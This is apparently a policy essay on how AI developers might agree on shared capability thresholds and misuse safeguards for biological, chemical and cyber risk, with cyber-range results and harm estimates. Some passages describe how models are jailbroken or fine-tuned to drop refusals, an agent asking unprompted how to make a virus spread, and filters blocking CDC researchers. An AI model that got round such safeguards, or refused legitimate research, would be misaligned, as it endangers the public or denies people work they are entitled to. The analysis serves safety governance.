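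A law that shields any company running a standard filter from liability has a different drawback. Birch will keep running its filter, but when users find a way round it, Birch has little reason to pay for a better one because the old one still gives it legal protection. Alder would want to fix the filter immediately.

Suppose Birch does drop its filter. Its model now answers legitimate biologists whom the other models sometimes block by mistake, and drug companies start to switch. Cedar follows if it loses enough customers. Alder still fears mass death, but its filter now achieves less. If the filter used to keep 100 people a year from getting dangerous answers, and 80 of them can now get those answers from Birch, it keeps only 20 from getting them, at the same cost.

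Whether moral grounds provide stability in that situation depends largely on which ones Alder has. If it believes that helping a mass murderer is wrong even if others would help him, it has as much reason to keep the filter as before. If it cares only about the number of deaths, it may decide to spend the money on vaccines instead. Rawls had a related worry about utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total or average welfare. He doubted that utilitarians would reliably protect basic liberties, since restricting some people's liberty might raise the total.

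Rawls also expected people to do their part in a fair arrangement only if they had reasonable assurance that others would do theirs. Anthropic and OpenAI behaved this way when they loosened their commitments, citing competitors. Neither change shows that the company stopped caring about the harm.

A signed agreement could supply some of that assurance. Alder, Birch and Cedar might have chosen the same filter without speaking to each other, and any of them could then drop it quietly. If they had publicly promised to keep it and allowed outsiders to check, a company that withdrew would at least damage its reputation. Birch's reasons still would not be moral ones, but it would have more to lose by acting on them, as it would under a well-written treaty.

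Rawls thought that a modus vivendi could become an overlapping consensus. Toleration began in Europe as a reluctant alternative to endless civil war. People saw that it worked and came to trust those who kept to it, and some religions revised their teachings to make room for it. He suggests that it is hard to believe people are damned after cooperating with them on fair terms for a long time. Something similar could happen inside Birch. It would have to hire biologists to run the filter, and after some years those biologists might defend it even when the lawyers no longer needed it. But the process Rawls described takes generations, and AI companies sometimes rewrite their safety policies several times in a year.

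### Partial in reasons and partial in subject

An agreement among AI developers can be partial in its reasons, meaning that the parties adopt the same rule on different grounds, as Alder, Birch and Cedar do. It can also be partial in its subject, meaning that it covers some dangers but not others, such as misuse but not loss of control. Writers who call an agreement "partial" don't always say which they mean.

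Whether companies share the same reasons is separate from how many dangers their agreement covers. Two companies might both oppose biological weapons because of the deaths they could cause, and sign an agreement that covers those weapons but not misaligned systems. Other companies could agree to let outsiders inspect all their systems for every kind of danger, even though one hopes to prevent a catastrophe and another hopes to satisfy its insurers.

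The remedies differ too. If the parties agree on the rules but not fully on the reasons for them, they can strengthen the agreement with penalties, inspections and laws that give each company a reason to stay. They can cover subjects the agreement leaves out only by agreeing on further rules.

Rawls deliberately limited his own conception of justice to a society's main institutions, and he thought this made it easier for people with different beliefs to accept. He also wanted to keep some questions off the political agenda, such as which religion is true. But he thought people needed a reason from their shared conception of justice to set a question aside, and that conflict over the question was not enough.

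For AI developers, this means they need a better reason for leaving out loss of control than their disagreement about it. They might say that nobody can yet measure it well enough to write a rule, or that they will deal with it in a separate agreement. Rawls accepted that some people consider a question too important to set aside, as a believer might who thinks a whole people's salvation depends on it. In that case, he said, the others may have to say openly that they think the believer is wrong. A company that expects to lose control of its systems might see its situation similarly. It could still sign a weapons agreement, as long as signing did not commit it to silence about loss of control.

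The line between misuse and misalignment can also be unclear. Suppose an AI agent working on a long task for a laboratory asks Birch's model how to make a virus spread more easily, and no person told it to ask. A rule against helping people who intend harm doesn't obviously apply. If the rule instead depends only on the content of the request, the companies can block the question without first deciding whether it is misuse or misalignment.

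### The proposal for AI policy

Maas and Stix (2021) proposed in *Bridging the gap* that people who work on AI policy use Sunstein's idea. They were concerned about a split between researchers who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, and those who worry about much more advanced systems. They thought the two groups would have more influence on governments together than apart.

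Stix and Maas's paper "Bridging the Gap" sets two conditions for agreeing on rules without agreeing on reasons. The disagreement has to look intractable, either because it is unlikely to be resolved soon or because there is too little time to work through it, and the parties have to share an urgent practical problem. One of its examples is what AI researchers should publish when others might misuse their work. Some people want restraint because they fear crime and disinformation, and others because they fear the open development of very advanced AI, but both groups could support the same rules for researchers.

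Maas and Stix draw support from the history of other technologies. In 1975, biologists and lawyers met at Asilomar in California to set standards for recombinant DNA, the technique of combining genetic material from different sources. During the Cold War, scientists who opposed missile defences agreed closely on their policy goals and helped bring about the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Their example of failure is nanotechnology, where a public quarrel in 2003 between two prominent researchers, Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley, left people with a caricature of the field.

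Three selected cases can't show that cooperation caused the successes, and none of the three was an agreement among companies competing to sell the same product. Scientists at Asilomar could be cautious in a way that Birch cannot if its customers are leaving. The proposal is more persuasive for officials and researchers than for developers, who would need inspections or penalties that a meeting of scientists could do without.

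Maas and Stix also warn that such an agreement may break suddenly over a new question, because the parties never work out where it ends. They see it as a stopgap, and people still need to argue about the deeper issues over time. If the parties settle too early on one policy, they may stop a conversation that would have led both sides to prefer a better one. If they agree only on a vague principle, such as "responsible AI development", the phrase hides their disagreement and changes nobody's behaviour. Maas and Stix suggest tying every agreement to a concrete policy.

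A misuse agreement among developers meets the urgency condition fairly well, given the evidence of AI-assisted hacking. It is less clear that their disagreement about misalignment is intractable. Meta added loss of control to its framework in 2026, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all now favour outside evaluators. If the companies are moving closer on misalignment, they have more to lose by settling for an agreement that leaves it out.

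### Agreement among people who dispute loss of control

Two groups of writers with opposed views of AI's future have tested how much they can agree on. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and rapidly become far more capable than people. The same month, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay predicting that AI will change society gradually, as electricity did.

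Narayanan and Kapoor disagree directly with the *AI 2027* side about loss of control. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* side expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor write in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people can control AI systems without first solving alignment, and that doing so doesn't seem particularly hard.

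That November, the two sides listed eleven points of agreement in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some members of both groups had looked for strong disagreements about the near future at a two-day workshop in July, and were surprised to find none. Both sides agree that nobody has solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They would not let current systems control data centres, nuclear weapons, technology companies or government decisions. They want independent auditors to evaluate models during and after training, whistleblowers to have stronger protection, and governments to watch for rapid, undisclosed increases in AI capabilities.

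Surprisingly, most of these points concern misaligned systems, the subject AI developers supposedly cannot agree about, and very few concern misuse. The writers agree on these rules for different reasons. Kokotajlo's side thinks alignment will be essential for much stronger systems because other means of control will fail. Narayanan and Kapoor think those other means will help manage AI's effects whether or not anyone solves alignment. For today's systems, both views lead to the same precautions.

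The essay avoids one of the dangers Maas and Stix describe, because its writers say where their agreement might end. Kokotajlo's side thinks it may eventually make sense to give AI systems important responsibilities, if people have rigorously shown them to be aligned or adequately controlled. On other points, the essay is as vague as Maas and Stix feared. For example, everyone can agree that AI must not make "important decisions" while disagreeing about whether hiring staff or approving a loan is important.

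Kokotajlo's side and Narayanan and Kapoor also gave up very little. Neither side sells AI models, so neither would lose customers by accepting an auditor. In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor say that common ground on policy matters more to them than shared beliefs, and warn that even the relatively easy measures will be a huge challenge in practice. The essay shows that disagreement about loss of control does not by itself prevent common rules, but it does not show how much commercial rivalry prevents them.

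### When a hard case needs the missing reasons

The main objection to shallow agreements is that they work only in easy cases. A rule can't cover everything, and when something unexpected happens, people normally ask what the rule is for. Parties who never agreed on its purpose can't settle the case that way.

Alder, Birch and Cedar have followed the same rule for years. Suppose a new virus is spreading, and a vaccine researcher asks a question that the filter blocks. Each developer now reads the rule differently. Alder wants to answer after comparing the lives a vaccine might save with the lives an attacker might take. Birch wants to refuse because it worries that a court will blame it if the researcher turns out to be an impostor. Cedar waits to hear from its customers.

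Sunstein's answer is to become more specific. The companies can agree that registered laboratories may ask certain questions during a declared outbreak, if someone has checked the researcher's identity and kept a record. They don't have to settle whether the filter exists to save lives or to prevent lawsuits. Alder accepts the rule because the vaccine will save lives, Birch because the record will help it in court, and Cedar because its hospitals want the vaccine. Judges extend narrow rulings in the same way, one case at a time. Sunstein also thinks people show each other respect when they decide no more than they have to. A company that loses an argument about outbreaks has not been asked to renounce its view of AI.

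Companies can agree on a rule without agreeing on reasons when the rule serves all of their reasons, but this works less well when they disagree about how much to do. Suppose the filter stops 95% of dangerous requests, and a better one would stop 99% at twice the cost. Alder wants the better filter, Birch will pay for it only if courts expect it, and Cedar's customers can't tell the difference. The companies can't settle this by narrowing the question, because they disagree about how much the extra 4% is worth, and that depends on why each of them wanted a filter. They could bargain over a number, or a government could set one, but either way they would have to revisit it whenever attackers improved.

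Another difficulty is that judges can wait for the next case to correct a mistake, but a developer whose model has just helped someone start an epidemic cannot. The companies would therefore have to work through the hard cases they can foresee before they happen, and name someone to decide the rest quickly.

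## Common thresholds for biological, chemical and cyber capability

Developers have to agree on which models need a safeguard before they can share it. Each company decides this with its own capability thresholds. The lower thresholds for biological weapons at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are worded similarly, but nobody has a good way to measure whether a model has crossed one. Their cyber thresholds are less alike, although testers can measure hacking ability much better.

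### What counts as dangerous help with a weapon

Anterola and colleagues set the three companies' wording side by side. The table paraphrases it as it stood in spring 2026.

| Developer | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | CB-1: significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage | CB-2: gives such help to, for example, expert-backed teams with moderate resources, for weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19 |
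| OpenAI | High: gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats | Critical: lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole engineering or synthesis cycle without people |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift level 1: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI | None |

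The lower thresholds describe roughly the same person, someone with little training who could not make a weapon alone, but they differ in ways that could change whether a model crosses them. Anthropic's covers making and using a weapon, while OpenAI's covers only making one. A model that could help a novice make a weapon but not release it would therefore cross OpenAI's threshold but arguably not Anthropic's. Google DeepMind describes attackers by their resources instead of their training. Its threshold also depends on how much harm the model would add, and therefore on how many people would attempt an attack.

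Other companies use the same labels for different abilities. According to METR's excerpts, Microsoft calls a model "Critical" if it significantly lowers the barriers to a low-skilled person making a known weapon, which is close to what OpenAI calls "High". Amazon's threshold requires that a non-expert could "reliably" produce and deploy the weapon, which is much harder than getting meaningful help with those tasks.

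Companies with similarly worded thresholds have reached different conclusions about their models. Anthropic has treated its leading models as past CB-1 since Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High that August, while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. In November, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold. Gemini may have been less useful to an attacker than the other models. Or Google DeepMind may have looked for evidence that its model was dangerous, while the other two looked for evidence that theirs were safe. Outsiders can't tell which from the published wording. A common threshold would need a rule for inconclusive tests. Requiring safeguards unless tests rule out the danger would match what Anthropic and OpenAI already do.

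### How far the industry got in 2025

In *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, tried to set out what its members have in common. The report drew on the frameworks of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and on discussions with outside specialists. It described an emerging consensus that a model needs further scrutiny or safeguards when it significantly enables people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats, compared with the other resources available to them.

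The Forum did not define "significantly", and it acknowledged that each developer must therefore use its own judgement. It found full agreement only on help for low-skilled attackers, and no shared position on help for trained biologists. It said that nobody yet knew which combination of test results would show that a model had crossed the threshold. It did not treat the threshold as a limit on release, because a person with excellent instructions still needs a laboratory and materials.

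The Forum discussed at more length which baseline a new model should be compared with. Suppose novices complete a laboratory task 4% of the time with the tools of 2021, 10% of the time with the chatbots already on the market, and 12% of the time with a new model. The new model triples their success compared with the 2021 tools, but multiplies it by only 1.2 compared with the existing chatbots. A company that always compares its model with the latest tools may never notice a large change, since five releases that each multiplied success by 1.2 would together multiply it by about 2.5. The Forum saw that a baseline fixed to a particular year would reveal such a change, but worried that it would become too inflexible as the wider risk changed. By 2030, a comparison with 2021 might put nearly every model over the threshold, including models that add nothing to what attackers already have.

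Companies could report how much danger a model adds compared with both the tools of a fixed year and current tools. The first comparison shows how much danger AI as a whole has added, and the second shows how much one company would add by releasing its model. The companies would still have to decide which number triggers the safeguards. The strongest models would probably cross either threshold, while a company a few months behind would prefer the comparison with current tools, because its own contribution would always look small.

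### The upper thresholds and chemical weapons

Developers agree much less on the upper thresholds. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold depends on the size of the catastrophe, while OpenAI's Critical threshold depends on whether the threat is new or the model can do the work without people. If a model helped a skilled team make a known agent capable of killing far more people than COVID-19 did, it could cross CB-2 without reaching Critical. If a model connected to laboratory equipment made a known, regulated agent by itself, it would reach Critical even if the agent could never cause a pandemic.

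Anthropic has had trouble with the wording of its CB-2 threshold. In its April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, it said that "many models already" gave significant help on a very literal reading of CB-2, but that this reading did not match the risks the policy was meant to address and that it would probably revise the text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. OpenAI had not published evaluations that put its Critical biological threshold into practice, according to Anterola and colleagues. Other developers would struggle to adopt a threshold that its own author doesn't take literally, or one that has no published evaluations.

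Chemical weapons have received less attention than the category names suggest. Anthropic and OpenAI each put chemical and biological weapons in one category, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon add nuclear and radiological weapons to theirs. The Frontier Model Forum's consensus covered only biology. Anterola and colleagues quote thresholds for both chemical and biological weapons but examine only infectious agents in detail.

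Nerve agents do not spread from person to person as pandemic pathogens do. In 1995, the Aum Shinrikyo cult released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people and injuring many more. California's Senate Bill 53 counts a risk as catastrophic when a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which is about the scale of that attack. A threshold that developers set with pandemics in mind could miss an attack of that size, so chemical weapons probably need a lower harm threshold and their own tests.

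### Cyber thresholds: what a model can do, or the harm it adds

OpenAI's High threshold for hacking depends on what a model can do, regardless of who uses it. A model reaches it by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. To reach Google DeepMind's threshold, a model must help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale. If a developer gave only ten vetted banks access to a model that can break into company networks, the model would reach OpenAI's threshold but might not reach Google DeepMind's, because the banks are unlikely to attack anyone.

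Another weakness of OpenAI's emphasis on automation, according to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is that AI might greatly strengthen human hackers before it automates their work. A tool that let one criminal do the work of twenty would be alarming even if he still had to direct every attack. Amazon avoids this problem by asking whether a person with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking could use the model to find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation. One condition in the threshold set by Magic, an American start-up, is that a model cuts a malicious expert's cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure to a tenth or less.

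Anthropic's main policy has no cyber threshold, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that a separate Anthropic document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, sets out risk tiers for cyber offences. The tiers take account of how novel and persistent an attack is and how much of it the AI automates.

### Expected harm and the price of public access

To compare such different thresholds, Anterola and colleagues convert them into one unit, the harm a model is expected to add in a year. They want a common minimum standard and a shared way of measuring it. They apply their formula (attacks per year × chance of success × harm per success) to ten kinds of cybercrime, from phishing to the sabotage of critical infrastructure, and choose figures for each so that the total without AI matches the estimated $500 billion a year. For ransomware and similar break-ins at large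 companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, which makes $100 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would lead to 10% more attempts and that 60% of these extra attempts would succeed, which adds 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion, of harm. The added harm across all ten kinds of cybercrime totals $67.9 billion a year.

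This total assumes public access, meaning that any customer can use the model over the internet. For other kinds of release, Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by a number representing how much of the model's ability attackers could obtain.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, on their own machines (open weights) | 2 | $135.8 billion |
| Any customer | 1 | $67.9 billion |
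| Any customer, with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.32 billion |
| The developer's own staff | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

The multiplier for vetted customers depends on the attacker. Anterola and colleagues assume that a state could pose as a legitimate customer much more often than an ordinary phisher, who would almost never pass the checks.

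They compare these results with $1 billion, the damage at which Senate Bill 53 counts a risk as catastrophic. Since $1 billion is about 1.5% of $67.9 billion, a developer would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what they would have if anyone could be a customer to stay under that threshold. For a limit of $500 million, the figure is about 0.7%.

The legal comparison is loose, and Anterola and colleagues admit part of the problem. The law's $1 billion is for damage from a single incident, while their figure is a yearly total, mostly from many small crimes. The law's cyberattack clause also covers only models acting without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who asks a chatbot to write phishing emails is supervising it, so the largest part of their $67.9 billion falls outside the clause.

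The inputs are weaker still. Only the total for cybercrime comes from outside research, and its wide interval puts the result anywhere from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for each kind of attack themselves, and the release multipliers have no source. Restricted access comes out under $1 billion because they assumed that vetting would exclude 99.9% of phishers. A company couldn't use the result to show that its own vetting works. For that, it would need to know how often its identity checks accept an impostor, how often users get round its filters, and how often thieves take over a vetted account.

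Anterola and colleagues are more confident that public access to such a model adds over $1 billion a year to the cost of cybercrime. They set the benefits of AI for defenders at zero, but they also test what would happen if defenders cancelled out all the added phishing, scams and other low-skill crime. That would cut the total by 73%, to $18.25 billion. Nearly all of the remainder depends on a 60% success rate taken from a simulated attack. When they instead multiplied estimates for each phase of a ransomware attack, they got 8.4%, and they leave the sevenfold difference unresolved. At 8.4%, the $18.25 billion falls to about $2.8 billion. If cybercrime also costs only $100 billion a year, it falls to about $0.55 billion. Getting below $1 billion takes all three favourable assumptions at once, so their conclusion is fairly strong, but less secure than they suggest.

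Their method also leaves out the harm from AI helping criminals succeed more often in attacks they would have attempted anyway, because it counts only the extra attacks that AI makes possible. If AI raised the success rate of the existing 50,000 attempts on large companies from 50% to 60%, the added harm from those attempts alone would be $20 billion.

By the same arithmetic, an older model that never completed the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion a year with public access, because the figures for phishing and scams don't depend on that test. Companies had been selling such models to the public for some time. The $1 billion line therefore can't distinguish a dangerous new model from its predecessors, so a common threshold needs another basis.

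### One completed attack

Anterola and colleagues propose a cyber threshold based on a model's performance in a cyber range, rather than on the dollar figures. A cyber range is a simulated network where testers can let a model carry out attacks without hurting anyone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has one in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take over a company's network. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model completed the whole attack. Every model would get the same supporting software and the same budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

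GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, both from April 2026, were the first models to finish all the steps. GPT-4o, from 2024, averaged 1.7 steps on a smaller budget, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, averaged 16. A yes-or-no result is harder to argue about than a word like "significant", and independent testers can check it. It also works equally well for companies that describe danger in terms of ability and those that describe it in terms of harm.

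The fixed budget is essential because models perform better with more tokens. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model that fails every attempt at 100 million tokens might succeed if a criminal group paid for more.

Anterola and colleagues also want to prevent a single lucky run from putting a model over the threshold, so they require the confidence interval for the model's completion rate to lie entirely above zero. This doesn't prevent it, because they use Clopper–Pearson intervals, whose lower end is above zero whenever there is at least one success, however many attempts were made. One completion in ten attempts, for example, gives an interval that starts at about 0.25%.

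The number of attempts determines how strict the threshold is. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of crossing it in ten attempts and a 92% chance in 50. A model that fails all ten attempts could plausibly still have a true success rate as high as 31%. Anterola and colleagues require testers to fix the number of attempts in advance, but a common standard would also need to set the same number for everyone, and ten looks too few.

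Their full proposal has higher levels, defined less exactly, for models that find and exploit unknown flaws by themselves and for models that break into well-defended targets. They also note that nobody could yet enforce even the lowest level, since Senate Bill 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework but not for missing a shared standard.

### Why there is no number for biology

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons. They divide an attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, preparing it for use, releasing it and avoiding detection. The attack's chance of success is the product of the chances of success at each stage, given success at the earlier stages.

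The effect of AI help depends on which stage of an attack it improves. Suppose, for illustration, that a novice has a 90% chance of getting through planning, 20% for enhancement, 50% for avoiding detection, and 10% for each of the other three stages. The chance of completing the attack is nine in 100,000. If a chatbot made planning certain to succeed, that chance would rise to ten in 100,000. If an AI system instead tripled the chance of preparing the agent properly, from 10% to 30%, the chance of completing the attack would rise to 27 in 100,000. The stages that need practical skill have much more room for improvement than planning does.

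This looks reassuring because language models have helped most with information, but Anterola and colleagues give two reasons not to rely on it. First, an attacker may have several ways to get through a stage, and two independent routes with a 10% chance each give a 19% chance that at least one works. Second, automated laboratories and specialized biological design software may turn practical obstacles into problems that AI can solve.

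They could not put real numbers into the formula. Researchers can check guesses about cybercrime against breach reports, but there is almost no modern record of sophisticated biological attacks, and the number of attempts per year is close to zero. There is also no biological equivalent of the 32-step range. Models already score near the maximum on written questions about planning. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory knowledge, leading models score about 52%, compared with about 22% for experts. None of the tests on their list specifically measures help with release. Anthropic's trials with experts come closest to testing the whole process, but other companies can't repeat them.

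So they describe what a threshold would look like once the evidence exists. Specialists would estimate how much a model helps at each stage of an attack and how unsure they are, and a computer would use those estimates to run thousands of simulations. A model might cross the threshold if it at least doubled the chance of a successful attack at the 90th percentile of the simulations, and if the gain came from acquiring materials, preparing the agent or releasing it. The rule would be cautious because a doubling in one simulation out of ten would be enough.

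It would also penalize uncertainty. If the wide interval around Hong and colleagues' estimate for novices is read as a probability distribution, its 90th percentile is about 2.1, just over the threshold of a doubling, even though the best estimate is well below it. A company in that position could get below the threshold by running a bigger trial. That is a good incentive to build into a common standard, as long as the companies agree beforehand on how to run the trials.

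### Two releases in April 2026

Anterola and colleagues test their cyber threshold on two releases 16 days apart. On April 7, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which the UK AI Security Institute found completed a 32-step attack in six of ten attempts. It also solved 73% of a set of expert-level hacking challenges. On April 23, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which completed the same attack in two of ten attempts, according to OpenAI's report on the model.

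OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High for cyber capability, added safeguards, started a trusted access programme and published the test results. Anterola and colleagues judge that Mythos Preview also met OpenAI's definition of High, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so the model triggered no rule in that policy. Under the threshold Anterola and colleagues propose, both companies would have had to act.

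The UK AI Security Institute reports three completions in ten for GPT-5.5, while Anterola and colleagues give two. The institute's earlier figure for Mythos Preview was three. Either number for GPT-5.5 triggers the threshold, and using three instead of two would add only about $3 billion to the harm Anterola and colleagues calculate for it. In ten attempts, two successes are compatible with a true rate between about 3% and 56%, and six with a rate between about 26% and 88%, so it would be rash to say from this test alone how much stronger Mythos Preview was.

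Anthropic nevertheless limited who could use it. It shared Mythos models with partners in Project Glasswing, who used them to look for flaws in their own systems. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July. In October, Anthropic merged the project into a programme with three levels of access. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applicants for the highest level.

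Anterola and colleagues are right that one company followed a published rule and the other did not, but they say little about the outcome. Anthropic's restrictions were, if anything, tighter than OpenAI's, so in this case its judgement protected people at least as well as a threshold would have. A threshold matters more for future releases. If a competitor had released something similar to everyone, Anthropic could have done the same without breaking any cyber rule in its main policy, and outsiders would have had no published threshold to hold it to. A common threshold would have removed that option for both companies.

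### Astra and the thresholds since

OpenAI's models soon went beyond the level that Anterola and colleagues had in mind. On September 1, OpenAI rated Astra Critical for hacking, having rated its earlier models, up to GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s Astra crosses a critical cybersecurity threshold. Here’s why it matters* reports that OpenAI nevertheless believed its safeguards reduced the risk enough for a release. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI's Astra Just Crossed A Line. Now The Rules Get More Complicated*, only a group of testers would have access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities at first.

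The released model is called GPT-6 Astra. CNA reports that OpenAI also gave the Critical rating to GPT-6 Cyber in November, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber. That model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the kernel of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, 588 of which were previously unknown.

A Critical rating requires safeguards that use a lot of computing. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of its computing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that OpenAI tightened its controls because of the attack on Hugging Face and the early evidence about Astra. A competitor with an equally capable model might not have to devote that much computing to safeguards. Anterola and colleagues compared the frameworks in July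 and found that neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had a cyber threshold equivalent to Critical. They concluded that the companies could not yet agree on one. Competitive pressure to devote less computing to safety is therefore strongest at the most dangerous capability level, where the companies share no wording.

The frameworks have also changed since. Anterola and colleagues used version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, although version 3.1 (2026) had come out in April. The update adds "tracked capability levels" in certain areas alongside the existing critical levels, according to a note Google DeepMind (2025) added to its post announcing version 3.0. Anthropic has changed its upper biological threshold, and OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Any common text would need a revision procedure, or it would be out of date within months.

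European rules may push the companies towards clearer levels. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for signatories to define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Astra has already reached Critical, the highest cyber level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with the new laws in mind, has its own tiers for cyber offence and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The proposed common threshold has a similar problem, because GPT-5.5 crossed it in April. Companies can use it to identify models that need basic safeguards, but not to distinguish GPT-5.5 from Astra. To do that, they would need to agree on a harder test than the 32-step attack before their models could pass it.

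## Common safeguards, and the models that lack them

The leading companies mostly rely on the same few measures to protect models that cross a threshold. These measures make misuse much harder on the best-defended services, but an attacker who fails there can try a model with weaker protection or none.

### One request, step by step

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025) lists measures that might stop someone with some training in biology from using a chatbot to make a virus more dangerous. It also notes which measures appear in the safety frameworks of all the industry association's members.

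As a first safeguard, developers can remove hazardous documents, such as detailed instructions for altering pathogens, from the text they train a model on. They find these documents by searching for particular terms or using software that recognizes dangerous material. But vaccine researchers need much of the same knowledge, and a model can sometimes reach a dangerous answer by combining harmless facts. The Frontier Model Forum adds in a longer report on safeguards that users can supply some of the missing knowledge themselves. Developers are also trying to remove knowledge of particular subjects from finished models, a technique called unlearning, but a modest amount of further training may restore it.

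If the model has learned the answer, its training may still lead it to refuse. Staff write examples of good refusals and train the model to imitate them. They also ask people to compare pairs of answers, then train the model to give answers like the preferred ones. This changes how the model responds without removing the underlying knowledge. People keep finding new jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer questions its developer trained it to refuse. Anyone who can train the model further can undo the refusals, sometimes with only dozens of examples. A model trained to refuse too much won't answer ordinary medical questions.

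Filters work separately from the model. One program, usually a smaller AI model, checks the user's question, and another checks the answer as the chatbot writes it and can stop it partway through. For its filters, Anthropic wrote rules about which content is allowed, had an AI system generate examples of each kind, and trained the filters on those examples. Some developers also use probes, simple programs that check the model's internal activity for warning signs. Probes take little computing power to run but usually need retraining for each new model. A filter that checks one message at a time can miss a dangerous project whose parts look innocent. Stricter filters also block more scientists. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported in July 2026 that Claude's restrictions had blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention who were working on a hantavirus outbreak.

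Account monitoring tracks what a person does over weeks. If someone keeps rephrasing the same refused question, software can flag the account for an employee to read. Microsoft does this on the cloud service where it sells OpenAI's models. The company can then close the account or, in severe cases, go to the police. Human reviewers handle ambiguous cases better than software, but they are slow, and users may not want strangers reading their conversations.

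The Forum points out that refusing openly may prompt the man to change tactics and make his activity harder to see. One experimental alternative is to slow his answers or make them less useful without telling him. An honest researcher whom the system misjudged would then get bad answers and not know why.

The service might also check the user's identity. In July 2025, the Forum still classed identity checks for biology as experimental. It noted that people can get past the checks with stolen identities, and that the checks may exclude legitimate users who want to stay anonymous. Trusted access has developed faster in cybersecurity, where OpenAI and Anthropic both vet customers for their strongest hacking tools. It is starting to appear in biology. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up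 to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google DeepMind plans to give the lab trusted access to its Gemini models.

The table below gives the Forum's classification.

| Safeguard | In members' frameworks, July 2025 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous training data | Some | Removes useful knowledge too |
| Unlearning | Some, and still experimental | Further training may reverse it |
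| Refusal training | All | Jailbreaks, and further training |
| Automated monitoring of questions and answers | All | Misses some divided projects, blocks some scientists |
| Filters that developers train specially | Some | Slow down answers, may misapply the rules |
| Monitoring accounts over time | Some | Privacy, and research that looks suspicious |
| Releasing in stages to larger groups | Some | Monitoring gets harder as access grows |
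| Blocking users in sanctioned countries | Some | Users can hide their location |
| Identity checks | Experimental | Stolen identities |

Refusal training and automated monitoring are the only safeguards common to every member, and a mention in a framework doesn't prove that a safeguard works or is always switched on. In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* compared four companies that had said their models might have dangerous biological abilities. Anthropic and OpenAI had published a reasonable outline of their filters and decent evidence that the filters worked. Google DeepMind had published almost nothing about its filters. xAI mentioned "filters" without explaining them, and its model answered direct questions about making sarin.

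### Keeping the model itself from thieves

None of these measures helps if someone steals the weights. Researchers grade protection against theft on a scale from Security Level 1 to Security Level 5, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, published in 2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes requirements for the top level, at which a developer could plausibly withstand a determined operation by the most capable states.

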